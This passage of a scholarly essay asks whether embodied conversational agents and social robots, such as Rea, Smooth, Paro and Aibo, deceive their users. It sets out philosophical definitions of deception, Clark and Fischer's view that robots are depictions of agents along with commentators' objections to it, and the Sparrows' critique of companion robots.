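# Deception by Embodied Conversational Agents: When a Depicted Character Misleads Its Users

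## What these agents are and what counts as deceiving someone

An embodied conversational agent is a computer-controlled character that talks with people and has a body, either shown on a screen or built as a robot. A group at the MIT Media Lab built an early example, Rea, around 2000. Rea appears life-sized on a projection screen and plays an estate agent. Bickmore and Cassell give a typical conversation in *Social Dialogue with Embodied Conversational Agents*. Rea asks a visitor whether they are one of the lab's sponsors, and the visitor says yes. Rea asks whether they came to the last sponsor meeting, then remarks, "I got so exhausted at the last sponsor meeting", and adds that its voice was going by the end. It then asks where the visitor would like to live.

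A human estate agent could truthfully make the same remark. The Rea software may well have been running at that meeting, but it cannot get tired and has no throat to strain. It is harder to say whether the remark deceived the visitor, who was standing in front of a projection screen, wearing a microphone, and can hardly have mistaken Rea for a real woman.

### Bodies, scripts and language models

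Bickmore and Cassell define embodied conversational agents by their use of speech, gesture, gaze, posture and intonation to reproduce the experience of talking face to face. People glance away before a long turn to keep the floor. Rea does too, partly for that reason and partly to cover the delay while the computer prepares the sentence. Rea also smiles as soon as the microphone picks up the user's voice. The smile looks like interest in what the user is saying, but the sound level triggers it. After many of Rea's small-talk remarks, the software ignores the content of the user's reply and moves the conversation on after any answer.

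A virtual human is an embodied conversational agent with a human appearance, shown on a screen or in virtual reality. A social robot is a physical machine built to interact with people by speech, gesture or expression. Roboticists have no agreed definition of a social robot (van Maris, Zook and colleagues, 2020, *Designing Ethical Social Robots*). Some require the robot to recognise others, join in social life and learn from it, while others require only that interaction be important to what the robot does. The looser definition suits the subject of deception better. Van Maris and colleagues chose to study robots that need little social cognition, partly because this lack raises ethical concerns, since the robots' behaviour suggests they can do more than they can. They programmed a Pepper, a humanoid robot made by SoftBank, to behave either with or without displays of emotion in front of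 older people in two retirement villages.

Robots and on-screen characters mislead in somewhat different ways. A robot shares the room with people and they can touch it, but its plastic and joints are usually visible. A character on a screen can have no visible signs of being artificial. According to *Embodied Conversational Agents* (Aylett, Lim and colleagues, 2023), designers can now build characters that for a short time nobody could tell from film of a real person.

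The range of things the characters can talk about has changed more than their appearance. Rea's designers wrote its lines in advance; a planning program chose the order, and the speech recogniser could recognise only the replies that the current line allowed for. More than a decade later, the characters built for *What Kind of Stories Should a Virtual Human Swap?* (Nasihati Gilani, Sheetz and colleagues, 2016) could each answer twenty "ice-breaker" questions with prepared stories. A language model, software trained on very large amounts of text to produce more of it, composes a new reply to whatever the user brings up. *Give and Take* (2025) examines an early commercial case, WHOOP Coach, a chat feature in a fitness-tracker app whose maker invites users to choose what they want to focus on. WHOOP Coach is text only, but the same kind of software can supply the words for an animated face or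 a robot.

This matters in practice when judging deception. Somebody at MIT wrote the line about exhaustion, and a critic could ask that person what they meant. When a language model produces a similar line, there is no writer to ask, and perhaps nobody at the company has ever read it.

### Lying, deceiving, pretending and being mistaken

Philosophers distinguish lying from deception, though in ordinary speech the words are interchangeable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) collects the standard definitions and the objections to each.

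On the traditional definition, a person lies when they believe a statement is false but make it to someone else, intending that person to believe it. A schoolgirl who knows she has homework but tells her friend she has none, hoping to be believed, has lied even if her friend doesn't believe her.

To deceive someone, on the traditional definition, is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. If no false belief results, there was only an attempt. A person can deceive without saying anything, as in Kant's example of a householder who packs a bag as though leaving on holiday in order to catch a thief. A person can also deceive by saying something true. A woman whose boyfriend asks whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week can truthfully answer that her former boyfriend has been ill for a fortnight, and leave out that she had a date with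 him last night. On most accounts a fake smile is not a lie, because it is not a statement, but it can deceive. Similarly, an embodied agent whose every sentence is accurate can still give a false impression through its gaze and nods.

Pretending, or make-believe, means acting or imagining as if something were so while knowing that it is not. An actor who announces on stage that he is dying says something untrue, but he neither lies nor deceives, because he does not intend the audience to believe it of him. The philosopher Don Fallis imagines a different actor, who delivers a line about his short life so that the audience will conclude that he, the actor, really has a fatal disease. On the traditional definition this actor is lying, even though the script and the theatre are the same, because he is trying to make the audience believe something untrue about himself.

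A person can also be mistaken without being deceived by anyone. Someone might think a white object is red because it is under a red lamp. Or one student might tell another about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and the other might assume it is about C. S. Lewis.

### Whether a deceiver must intend to deceive

Philosophers disagree about the case of the two Lewises. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, among others, hold that a person can deceive without meaning to, which would mean the first student deceived the second. Thomas Carson, Jennifer Saul and many others hold that deception, like lying, is intentional. They use "mislead" for causing a false belief, whether or not on purpose.

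The same dispute matters more in robotics, because much of what misleads users may be unintended. Care homes use Paro, a furry robot seal, to comfort older people. If a resident comes to believe Paro is alive, but its makers never intended anyone to think so, then on Carson's definition no one has deceived the resident. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, reject that conclusion. They focus on the person deceived rather than the deceiver, and use human and animal examples to argue that false beliefs can arise without anyone intending them. Sætra (2021), in *Social robot deception and the culture of trust*, also starts from the expectations of the person who may be deceived. He still requires an actual false belief for deception, and he makes allowance for settings such as a theatre, where people have reason to expect untruth.

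If deception doesn't require intention, the red lamp counts as a deceiver, and calling something deception no longer implies that anyone did wrong. But if intention is required, a company can avoid the charge by not finding out what its customers believe. To some extent, the two sides want to use the word for different purposes. One is to assign blame, which depends on what the makers had in mind, and the other is to decide whether a resident needs protection, which depends on what the resident thinks.

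The gap between intentional and unintentional deception is also narrower in practice than the definitions suggest. Van Maris and colleagues call deception unintentional when a feature of the robot raises expectations that nobody foresaw, and intentional when the deceiver is aware that it will raise false ones. This definition requires only awareness, not a purpose to deceive, and a company that has read its users' letters will often have that awareness. Many philosophers also count it as deception to sustain a false belief that the person would otherwise have lost. Chisholm and Feehan go further and include letting a false belief stand, as parents do when they never correct a child's belief in Santa Claus. So even if a maker did not set out to deceive anyone, it becomes hard to claim that it never intended to once it knows that some users believe the character loves them and keeps shipping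 the lines that sustain that belief.

None of this requires the machine to intend anything. Sætra holds that a robot, strictly speaking, cannot deceive but can be the tool of deception. He compares robots to elaborate costumes that a designer wears at a masquerade. When the costume fools a guest, the person inside did the fooling. Similarly, a customer who types false answers into a bank's cash machine lies to the people at the bank, and the machine only transmits the lie. A virtual human transmits a false message in the opposite direction, from its makers to the customer.

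Sætra assumes, without trying to prove it, that robots cannot own their actions, and he acknowledges that robot agency is widely debated. The argument does not depend heavily on this assumption, because even if some future system had intentions of its own, its makers could still use it to deceive, much as people use other people.

The costume comparison fits language models less well, because the people behind the character do not know what it will say next. Sætra argues that people who design a machine to be unpredictable are responsible for what it does. That establishes their responsibility, but it does not show that they intended the false belief. Under Carson's amended definition, a deceiver intentionally causes someone to believe something false that the deceiver does not believe to be true. The deceiver need not believe it is false. In an example from the literature, a man who has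 no idea whether a bridge is safe persuades a woman that it is. A company that presents its agent as a reliable adviser, without knowing whether the advice is sound, is in much the same position whenever the advice turns out to be wrong.

It is also hard to say who counts as the deceiver. Sætra's candidates are the producer, the distributor and the owner who puts the robot to use. Some philosophers would accept fewer candidates, because they require the deceiver to have created the misleading evidence. On their view, a man who writes a book purporting to prove that there are vampires in England deceives the reader it convinces, but a man who merely gets someone to read another author's book does not. A care home that buys a robot and sets it in front of a resident looks more like the second man. Excusing the home on these grounds seems too generous if it knows exactly what the resident will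 conclude, which is a reason to prefer Sætra's wider list when deciding who is responsible for the result.

### What a user can be wrong about

A user can be wrong about whether the agent is a machine, whether it has feelings or understanding, who controls it and why, or facts about the outside world. These four beliefs are worth distinguishing because a user can be right about one and wrong about another. Danaher's *Robot Betrayal* instead sorts robot deception into three types, according to what the signal misrepresents.

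The most familiar of these is whether the agent is a machine. Hardly anyone gets this wrong with a visible robot or a cartoon-like figure, but mistakes are more likely when the face could pass for film of a person, or when there is only a voice or text to go on. The mistake can change how people behave. Sætra cites experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, where people cooperated more with machines that hid their nature than with machines that did not.

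A user who knows that Rea is a program may still not know whether it has feelings or understands what they say. Van Maris and colleagues use the term "emotional deception" for the misrepresentation of an emotional state. They warn that a user who believes a robot has the emotions it displays may put the robot's well-being before their own, or rely on it without using their own judgment.

Who controls the agent, and for what purpose, is easier to overlook. Rea's planning program keeps a running score of how close Rea and the user have become. Each topic requires a minimum score, and the minimum for money is high. So before asking what the user can afford, Rea remarks that Boston has become expensive, which raises the score and steers the talk toward prices. The user hears small talk and cannot know that it is meant to prepare for the next question. In Bickmore and Cassell's experiment with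 58 people, the planner was not running, and a human operator behind the projection screen controlled Rea from a matching script.

People's beliefs about who controls an agent can change their behaviour, regardless of who actually controls it. *It's Only a Computer* (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment in which people talked to a virtual interviewer designed for mental-health screening. The researchers told some participants that software ran the interviewer and others that a colleague in another room controlled it. Either software or a human operator was actually in control, regardless of what participants had been told, so some were misinformed in each direction. The researchers analysed data from 154 participants, after excluding people who did not believe what they were told and some sessions that had gone wrong. Those who believed they were talking to a computer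 reported less fear of disclosing things about themselves and less effort to make a good impression. Who was actually in control affected only their ratings of the system's usability. The effect did not depend on anyone mistaking the animated interviewer for a real person. A participant who wrongly believed that software was in control was less guarded than they would have been had they known about the operator.

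Finally, an agent can mislead users about plain facts, such as what a flat costs or whether a medicine is safe. A false answer would mislead in the same way if it came from a leaflet, although the agent's trusted manner may make it more persuasive. Sætra notes research on overtrust, in which people follow a robot's poor advice against their own judgment.

A single speech can leave a listener with some of these beliefs true and others false, as one script by Nasihati Gilani and colleagues shows. They wrote two versions of a character called Arnold, who tells the user about meeting the American football player Hines Ward. In the first, Arnold has a human past and met Ward "one time in college", when Ward was signing autographs. In the second, Arnold is openly a virtual human, who regrets that he cannot collect an autograph but has the conversation logs. This Arnold is honest about what he is,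 but he also says he was pleasantly surprised by how down to earth Ward was, which attributes a feeling to software, and that Ward missed a flight to keep talking, which is a claim about a real person's actions. A listener could correctly believe that Arnold is a machine and still hold false beliefs about the surprise and the flight.

### The puzzle

People respond to these characters as though someone were there. Bickmore and Cassell describe August, an animated character in a public kiosk that gave information about restaurants and other local facilities. More than 2,500 people spoke to it, and about a third of their roughly 10,000 recorded utterances were social. Nasihati Gilani and colleagues report that when museum visitors questioned a virtual soldier called Sergeant Blackwell, they treated him in human terms in almost 97 per cent of their questions and asked about the technology in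 about 3 per cent.

Those figures record what people said, not what they believed. A visitor who asks the sergeant where he grew up may be playing along, testing the software, or half forgetting what it is. Clark and Fischer (2022), in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, start from the observation that people know social robots are mechanical artefacts and yet interact with them as if they were actual agents. They explain this by proposing that people treat the robot as a depiction of an agent, as they would a puppet. Ziemke and Thellman (2023) find the behaviour less puzzling than Clark and Fischer do, and think a simpler account, based on the traits people attribute to robots, can explain it. Aylett and colleagues, who were designing a storytelling agent for people with Alzheimer's disease, describe a human capacity for believing and not believing at the same time. They also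 wanted to find out whether their own users would pretend the agent was sentient or think it was.

The uncertainty is a practical problem for designers of such agents. A user who knows that the agent is an artefact may still respond to it as if it were a person, and leave with a false belief about what it feels, who is listening or what is true.

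## The view that users knowingly play along with a depiction

Clark and Fischer hold that people treat a social robot as a depiction, a physical thing that its makers intend people to take as representing something else. In their view, people see the machine for what it is, imagine the character it represents, and talk to the character. Most adults have spent thousands of hours looking at pictures and watching plays, films and puppets, and Clark and Fischer think this experience is all anyone needs to deal with a social robot. If they are right, someone who thanks a robot is no more confused than someone who boos the villain at a pantomime.

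Clark and Fischer offer the depiction view as an improvement on several older explanations. The best known is the media equation, Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass's claim that people automatically apply the social rules of human contact to computers and other media. In one experiment from that tradition, people learned some facts from a computer and then judged its knowledge. They judged it more knowledgeable about technology than about romance when it had a male voice, and the reverse when it had a female voice. Clark and Fischer accept that such effects occur, but they think the media equation doesn't explain why people respond socially to something they know is an artefact, or why some people don't.

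### From marble to David, and from machine to Asimo

Clark and Fischer's first example is Michelangelo's *David*, a piece of Carrara marble a little over five metres tall in a gallery in Florence. They call the stone, before anyone interprets it, the base scene. A visitor picks out some of its features as meaningful, chiefly the shape of a muscular man with something slung over his shoulder, and ignores the plinth. A nearby sign identifies the man as the biblical David. The stone interpreted as a statue of somebody is the depiction proper. It guides the visitor in imagining the scene depicted, in which David prepares to attack Goliath.

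In Michelangelo's David, the marble, the statue and the man correspond part by part. One portion of the marble forms a sculpted right hand, which represents David's own hand holding a stone. The interpretation matters as much as the shape. If Michelangelo had labelled the same marble "Apple picker", visitors would imagine a different man doing something else.

People move between these three ways of looking without noticing. A visitor can point at the statue and say "It came from a quarry in Carrara," "It is a Michelangelo," or "He is about to kill Goliath." Listeners do not conclude from the last remark that the visitor thinks marble can kill.

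Clark and Fischer analyze Asimo, Honda's humanoid robot, in the same way, as a base, a depiction and a character. The base is a machine of metal, plastic and sensors. The depiction includes its head, arms and legs, but not the hinges in its finger joints. The character is a male, humanlike being named Asimo who climbs stairs and likes to kick footballs. When the machine's foot moves, the depiction's foot moves, and Asimo kicks. The machine has no eyes or mouth, but people eventually infer that Asimo can see and talk. Clark and Fischer say the hardest things to infer are a character's capacities, such as how much language it understands and what it knows.

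The analysis applies easily to virtual humans. Rea's base is a projection screen and software. The figure on the screen is the depiction, and the character is an estate agent who finds sponsor meetings tiring. On this reading, Rea's remark about being exhausted describes the character, not the software. A visitor who takes it that way forms no false belief.

### Engaging with the character, appreciating the depiction

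When Laurence Olivier played Hamlet at the Old Vic in 1937, the audience watched him deliver lines to Vivien Leigh while imagining Hamlet speaking to Ophelia in medieval Denmark. Clark and Fischer call the performance and the imagined events two layers of activity. Engagement means becoming absorbed in the imagined events, and appreciation means keeping track of the performance and how it relates to those events. Engaged spectators felt horror when Hamlet killed Polonius, but they also appreciated that the sword was fake, so nobody rushed on stage to detain Olivier.

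A person can appreciate a depiction without engaging with it, as a bored critic might. Clark and Fischer also hold that engagement requires at least some appreciation, so someone who talks to a robot without realizing that it represents anything would be making a mistake rather than engaging with a character in their sense.

People imagine the character depicted by a puppet, doll or robot as present in their own world, whereas spectators of a play such as Hamlet imagine themselves in Denmark as silent, invisible observers. On television in 1964, the ventriloquist Edgar Bergen had his dummy, Charlie McCarthy, ask Bergen's daughter Candice to go dancing. She said "Great idea!" and proposed the watusi. She was pretending that McCarthy had asked her there and then, though she knew that her father controlled the dummy. To answer a character, a person has to imagine it in the same place and at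 the same time as the prop. So when the robot Asimo's head turns, the user imagines the character Asimo turning to look at them at that moment.

Characters imagined in this way can do real things. If a man called Ben kicks a ball back and forth with Asimo, the ball and the kicks are real. Clark and Fischer call this property curious and do not discuss it further, but it matters a great deal for deception. The poisoned wine in *Hamlet* cannot hurt the audience, whereas a character in the user's living room can give real directions and medical advice, and can ask for a real credit card number.

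### Smooth and the three Danes

Clark and Fischer's main example of people interacting with a robot is a short encounter with Smooth, an armless robot that serves drinks. Smooth approaches three Danish adults, whom Clark and Fischer call Arne, Beth and Carl. It greets them in English and asks whether they would like something to drink. Arne walks round it to see what it is carrying and says in Danish that it has water. Beth looks at the robot and says yes. Smooth turns so that she can reach the glasses on its back. She takes one, and the robot turns round again and says "Cheers!" Beth lifts her glass slightly, answers "Cheers" and laughs. Then, still smiling at the robot, she tilts her head towards the men and speaks to them in Danish, while Arne gets out his phone to film.

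Beth played along and the two men did not, though they could see what she was doing. If social responses were simply automatic, all three should have responded. Within seconds of the toast, Beth also turned away from Smooth and talked about it in another language. Doing that to a person would be very impolite, so she was apparently treating Smooth as an object by then. She also attended to Smooth selectively, accepting its toast even though it had no arm to raise a glass, much as a visitor to the *David* ignores the plinth.

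This is a plausible reading, but others fit the same scene. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article with commentaries by other researchers, and several offer alternatives. Yochanan Bigman, Nicholas Surdel and Melissa Ferguson point out that people vary in how much humanity they attribute even to other people, and that these attributions shift during a conversation. Customers can also talk across a waiter without thinking the waiter is a puppet. Dawson Petersen and Amit Almor remark that anyone who has worked in the service industry knows what it is like when customers treat them as machinery.

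Beth's laughter suggests she was playing a game, but the scene cannot show whether she thought Smooth had understood her, or whether she had any view on the matter. Clark and Fischer also cite larger studies of children with a robot called Robovie, of owners of the robot dog Aibo, and of how often people return a robot's greeting. These show similar mixtures of attitudes.

### Who is responsible for what the character does

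Every depiction of an agent involves a character, recipients who are meant to imagine it, and authorities who are responsible for what the character says and does. For the *David*, these are David, the gallery's visitors and Michelangelo. A production of *Hamlet* has several authorities, since audiences credit Shakespeare with the script, the actors with the acting and the company with the staging. The authorities for the robot Asimo are its designers, makers and owners.

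Clark and Fischer compare a robot's position to an employee's. If a bakery server insults a customer, the customer blames the server but holds the bakery legally responsible. Similarly, a pupil whose robot tutor makes mistakes in mathematics may blame the tutor, but will hold the school or the robotics company responsible.

Another of their own examples exposes a weakness in the comparison. Clark once rang a hotel in Long Beach, California, and found that the woman taking reservations was in Rapid City, South Dakota, close to where he grew up. The two chatted about home before returning to business. John Carroll objects in his commentary that the woman could step out of her role whenever she chose, whereas a robot never acts on its own authority. A robot's small talk is therefore always part of the job. Rea chats about Boston to prepare for a question about money, and a visitor who hears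 this as an employee taking a moment off has misunderstood it.

A robot's authorities are also harder to see. Candice Bergen's father sat beside the dummy, and puppets have strings, but a robot has no such visible sign that someone else controls it. Clark and Fischer acknowledge that sophisticated users may think of programmers and manufacturers while others have no idea who is in control. Some suspect that a hidden person is operating the robot, and they are often right, because many researchers use the Wizard of Oz technique, in which someone out of sight produces the robot's speech and movements. Nathan Caruana and Emily Cross add in their commentary that the technique usually relies on participants believing the robot acts by itself.

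The Wizard of Oz technique is named after L. Frank Baum's novel, in which the Wizard speaks through an enormous artificial head from behind a screen. Clark and Fischer quote the scene to show that a robot operated this way is literally a ventriloquist's dummy. But the scene also counts against their view that users knowingly play along. The unmasked Wizard tells Dorothy that he threw his voice so that "you thought it was coming out of the Head". She was deceived, not playing along, because she did not know about the man behind the screen. An audience that did know could have treated the same head as a puppet.

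### Props and games of make-believe

Clark and Fischer's explanation of how people imagine characters draws on the philosopher Kendall Walton's general theory of fiction in *Mimesis as Make-Believe* (1990). Walton starts from children's games, such as one in which children in a wood agree that tree stumps are bears. He calls the stumps props and the agreement a principle of generation, meaning a rule that determines what is true in the game. If there is a stump in a thicket that nobody has noticed, then in the game a bear is lurking there, and a child who says the thicket is safe is wrong. What is true in a fiction therefore does not depend on what any one player imagines. Walton regards novels, paintings and plays as props in similar games for adults.

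The players can be props too. A child who runs from a stump makes it true in the game that she is running from a bear, and Beth makes it true that she is drinking with Smooth when she lifts her glass. Walton's *Fearing Fictions* (1978) extends this to feelings with the example of Charles, who watches a film in which a green slime heads straight for the camera. Charles shrieks, clutches his chair and says afterwards that he was terrified, but he never thinks of leaving or calling the police. Walton concludes that Charles was afraid of the slime only in his game, where his pounding heart was one of the props.

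Clark and Fischer (2023) take a less strict view of emotion in *On depicting social agents*, their reply to commentators. They treat sadness at a film as real sadness about a fictional event, and an owner's satisfaction in playing with Aibo as equally real. This seems the better view of robots, since a person who knows that the character is imaginary can still become attached to it and grieve if the company switches it off.

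Other philosophers have extended the make-believe account to chatbots and voice assistants, which have no bodies. They think users can pretend without consciously deciding to. For example, a bereaved person can pretend to talk to a dead friend by writing to a chatbot that imitates the friend, then waiting and replying as they used to, while knowing that the friend is dead. They need not picture the friend typing at the other end.

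These philosophers are especially interested in what users imagine the agent does while they are away. A film shows only some moments of a character's life, and viewers fill in the rest. They assume that Mary Poppins still exists between the scene where she arrives by umbrella and the one where she dances on the rooftops. Sitcom characters change jobs and go on holiday between episodes. Similarly, someone who talks to an artificial companion several times a day may imagine it living its own life when the app is closed. On this view, the fuller the life users imagine for the agent, the more they will care about it. Software that learns or completes tasks between conversations would encourage users to imagine such a life.

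This is a conjecture rather than an experimental result, and it may suit an app better than a robot, whose owner can see it standing in the corner with its power off. Another important difference from Mary Poppins is that there is a fact about what a companion's software did overnight, whereas outside the story there is none about what she did between scenes. The software may have done nothing, or the company may have been using the day's conversation to train its next model. A user who imagines that the companion was missing them has filled the gap with fiction, when they might have preferred to know the truth.

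### Do people treat robots as real agents?

Alexander Eng, Yam Kai Chi and Kurt Gray object that people dealing with an actual robot treat it as a real social agent, and that talk of depictions belongs in journal articles. They compare robots to the actors in a haunted house, where visitors know beforehand that the werewolves are not real but scream anyway when one chases them down a dark corridor. They also cite an experiment modelled on Stanley Milgram's obedience studies, in which researchers told people to switch off a robotic cat and said that this would wipe its memories and personality. When the cat pleaded, people apologised to it and argued with it, and one said, "No! I really have to do it now, I'm sorry!"

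Clark and Fischer reply by distinguishing "real" from "realistic". A toy dog can be realistic, but it makes no sense to call a real dog realistic. They define a genuine social agent as a living being that can interact socially with humans, so no robot is one. They add that anyone who says people see a robot *as* a real agent concedes that it only looks like one, and therefore that it depicts one.

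The last step does not follow. Someone can see a rope as a snake even though the rope does not depict a snake and the person is not pretending. The reply shows at most that robots are not agents, which leaves open whether the people apologising to the cat were playing along or had made a mistake. Still, the haunted house is a poor example for Eng and colleagues too. Its visitors bought tickets and do not call the police, which suggests they know it is an act even when they scream.

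Ori Friedman and Arber Tasimi argue that it is hard to tell from people's behaviour whether they are only pretending that a robot is an agent. People who are pretending normally hold back, as children do when they "eat" plastic fruit without biting it. But someone could also hold back with a robot because they take it for a real agent of a limited kind. People buy and sell dogs, in some cases speak to them only in commands, and hold their owners responsible for damage, yet nobody infers that they regard dogs as depictions. So people's willingness to sell a robot, or to sue its owner over a dented car, is weak evidence that they regard the robot as a depiction. Friedman and Tasimi think it would be easier to confirm the opposite view, that people take robots for real agents. If people campaigned for robots' welfare for the robots' own sake, that would suggest they held this belief.

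### Claims about robots and claims about people

Bertram Malle and Xuan Zhao accuse Clark and Fischer of moving between the claim that robots are depictions and the claim that people think of them as depictions. The second claim is about psychology and needs psychological evidence. Malle and Zhao accept that most current social robots are no more than depictions but doubt that people treat them as such. People spontaneously adopt a robot's visual perspective and credit it with a personality and moral capacities, more so when it looks human. Malle and Zhao see no sign that these responses are directed at an imagined character rather than at the robot itself. In their view, people have fallen for an illusion, which designers create by exploiting habits people formed in dealing with one another.

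In their reply, Clark and Fischer object to several commentators' use of the phrase "mere depictions". They say it would be absurd to call *King Lear* a mere depiction, because that ignores the story, which is what audiences care about and remember. They also restate their proposal that designers make social robots to be depictions of social agents, and that people construe them that way.

The complaint about "mere" is fair, but it does not answer Malle and Zhao's objection, and the restatement still contains both claims, one about design and one about users. A robot's name, face and voice are good evidence of what its designers intended, but users may not take it as intended, just as a listener may take a joke literally. The objection therefore does not refute the claim about design, but the claim about users remains a hypothesis. It could be true of Beth and false of the next person Smooth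 approaches.

### Responses that people do not choose

Other commentators argue that much of what people do with robots is involuntary. Frank Förster, Frank Broz and Mark Neerincx describe a man whose job was to teach the names of shapes to Deechee, a childlike robot. At first he talked to it roughly as one would to a toddler. Then he decided that single words would suit its learning algorithm better, and he used only those for several sessions. But when Deechee began saying "done" at the wrong moments, he briefly forgot to treat it as a machine to be programmed and explained to it that "I say well done", and that Deechee should not say it.

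Reeves, one of the two originators of the media equation, points out that when the camera in an IMAX film passes over a mountain ridge, viewers feel their stomachs rise without thinking about what represents what.

In their original article, Clark and Fischer argued that social responses cannot be wholly automatic, since people differ in whether they respond at all, though parts of the process, such as understanding speech, are automatic. In their reply, they welcome Reeves's point. Spectators at *Hamlet* have to imagine the stabbing as the actor lunges, without time to reflect, and such quick responses are part of why depictions are absorbing. This is their most successful answer, because an involuntary response is not a belief, and viewers who feel their stomachs rise still know that their seats have not moved.

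But the answer also weakens the idea that users play along willingly. Deechee's teacher was trying not to play along, but slipped. Someone who agrees to play a game has not agreed to every effect it will have on them, especially if they cannot stop at will.

Jonas Blatter and Eva Weber-Guskar, who are sympathetic to the account, raise a similar difficulty about emotions. People frightened by a horror film do not normally run from the cinema, yet soldiers have risked their lives to save the robots they worked with. Blatter and Weber-Guskar suggest that people may separate the machine from the character in their thinking but not in their emotions. Clark and Fischer answer that people do not always suppress their reactions to fiction either. Clark sometimes yells "Watch out!" at characters on television. But yelling at a television puts no one in danger, and a soldier who risks death for a robot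 goes well beyond what fiction usually leads people to do.

### Why people can play along and still be wrong

The account is compatible with some people being deceived. It describes how people respond when they appreciate that a robot is a depiction, and Clark and Fischer say that this appreciation varies. Two-year-olds have only the most basic grasp of it, and adults differ in how well they understand robots, as they do with stunt doubles and fake blood. In Walton's example of children pretending that stumps are bears, a hiker who mistakes a stump for a bear at dusk is not playing the game, even if he runs just as the children do.

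Carroll applies this to Smooth's opening line, in which the robot wonders whether people would like a drink. He counts it as deception if someone concludes from the line that Smooth can wonder or understands thirst. He contrasts Smooth with Chatty Cathy, a doll that said "I love you" when a child pulled a ring in its back. The ring was a constant reminder of where the words came from, and Smooth has no such reminder.

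Accidents can also remind users that they are looking at a depiction. Clark and Fischer agree with commentators who say that people stay immersed until something goes wrong, such as an actor forgetting a line or a robot suddenly stopping, and then notice the prop again. Engineers try to eliminate such failures, and as they succeed, users have to rely more on what they already know about the machine.

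Even a user who never forgets that the character is imaginary can form false beliefs about the machine. Nao, a small humanoid robot, has what look like eyes and ears in the usual places. According to Clark and Fischer, its cameras are in its mouth and forehead, its microphones are in its forehead, and its ears are loudspeakers. They use this example to show how selective depictions are, and how little this selectivity hampers people's imagination. But an owner who knew that Nao was a machine might still cover its eyes for privacy, unaware that the cameras in its mouth and forehead were still filming.

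## The view that lifelike agents deceive by design

The owner who covers Nao's "eyes" has drawn a false conclusion from the shape of the robot's head, which its designers chose. Critics think lifelike design also leads users into much bigger mistakes, such as believing that a robot is fond of them. Tech Policy Press' *AI Chatbots Are Emotionally Deceptive by Design* makes this criticism of chatbots, comparing their human-like replies to "dark patterns", the tricks that some apps use to manipulate people.

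An agent can be called deceptive "by design" even if the company behind it doesn't want to mislead its customers. *Chatbots Are Not People* (2023), a report by the American consumer group Public Citizen, counts a system as deceptive if it can "systematically" cause false beliefs. That definition would include a face that misleads one owner after another, but not a single misunderstanding like that of the student who thought of the wrong Lewis.

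### Comfort that depends on a mistake

Robert and Linda Sparrow's *In the hands of machines?* (2006) responds to proposals to use robots as carers and companions for older people. The Sparrows accept that machines might usefully help staff to turn a bedridden patient or carry meal trays, provided this doesn't lead to staff cuts, but they object to robots that offer affection. They observe that roboticists tend to put words like "friends" and "emotions" in inverted commas when writing about robots, and so concede that the words don't quite apply. A friend's tears mean something partly because the friend can suffer and die too, and a robot can't. If robots ever became capable of real love, the Sparrows say, there would presumably be nothing wrong with having relationships with them.

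Their argument can be set out in six steps:

1. Robots cannot love, befriend or care about anyone. They can only imitate these things.
2. When people gain significant and lasting comfort from feeling that a robot cares for them, it is because they believe, consciously or unconsciously, that it does. *(The make-believe view denies this premise.)*
3. Most people want to be loved and cared for, and not merely to believe that they are.
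4. Comfort that depends on a false belief leaves this desire unmet. It is therefore no real gain in well-being, and it may be a harm, because people who misunderstand their situation are less able to get what they want.
5. Anyone who gives people robots in order to comfort them in this way intends to deceive them, which is wrong even if it makes them happy.
6. So it is wrong to use robots in roles where people need care, companionship and affection.

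The third and fourth steps draw on Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that gives people convincing experiences of a much better life than their own. The Sparrows think most people would refuse to exchange their lives for it. That supports the third step better than the fourth, because someone who enters Nozick's machine gives up everything else, whereas someone with a robot may spend only an hour of the afternoon with it. The Sparrows also grant that, other things being equal, it is better for people to be happy than sad. A resident who sleeps well because she thinks the robot by her bed is fond of her still benefits from the sleep. But she does not have the affection she thinks she has, and she may stop looking for it elsewhere.

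The second step matters most for the make-believe view. If users imagine a caring character while knowing that it is a machine, as Clark and Fischer hold, their comfort need not rest on a mistake. Fischer makes this reply to the Sparrows in *Why Collaborative Robots Must Be Social (and even Emotional) Actors*, where she argues that whether people are deceived is an empirical question. She points to the differences in how people respond and to research showing that even children know quite well they are dealing with a machine. She concludes that if social signals do not deceive people, the ethical problems about deception disappear.

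Fischer is right that the Sparrows assumed an answer to an empirical question. But the research she cites does not settle it either. The second step is about what people believe the robot feels, and a child can know that a robot dog is a machine and still think it is pleased to see her.

Fischer's defence of emotional displays also covers only the signals that people and robots need to work together. A robot at a railway station should sound sorry when it announces a delay, because people expect this of anyone giving bad news, whatever the speaker feels. In a study she reports, people rated a robot that gave bad news without showing empathy as less friendly, warm and polite. But she calls a robot that drives around displaying a happy or sad mood "misleading at best, if not manipulative". Her defence therefore largely excludes the Sparrows' main target, a robot that offers affection as a service.

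But one of Fischer's experiments shows that removing human-like signals doesn't guarantee an accurate impression. People taught a robotic wheelchair the names of places in a flat. For some of them, the wheelchair confirmed what it had heard ("I understood fridge") before asking its next question. For the others, it just asked the question. Those who heard the confirmations, three at most, showed it six places on average, while the others showed it ten. Fischer thinks that announcing a success made people suspect that failures were common. A designer who follows Tech Policy Press's advice to make chatbots less human-like could have the same problem.

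In a footnote, the Sparrows accept that people might be amused and amazed by a robot without any delusion about it, but they compare this to having an interesting view out of the window, which is pleasant but a poor substitute for human contact. Defenders of the make-believe view therefore have to show that pretence can give more than slight, passing comfort. People's lasting love of certain novels suggests that it can, and the Sparrows offer no evidence to the contrary. Their pessimism was also partly due to the robots of the time, which they thought could not hold a normal adult's interest for more than a few hours. Chatbot characters can now keep up a social connection for weeks or months, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Make-Believe Allows Deep Emotional Bonds Without Moral Guilt*, a report on a 2026 paper by the philosopher Tom Roberts.

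### Harm without intention

The Sparrows accuse people of intending to deceive, and intent is hard to prove. *The March of the Robot Dogs* (Sparrow, 2002) quotes publicity that called Aibo "a true companion with real emotions and instincts". Yet Sparrow doubts that its designers thought of it that way, and suspects that most of the roughly 90,000 buyers believed they were getting a cool toy.

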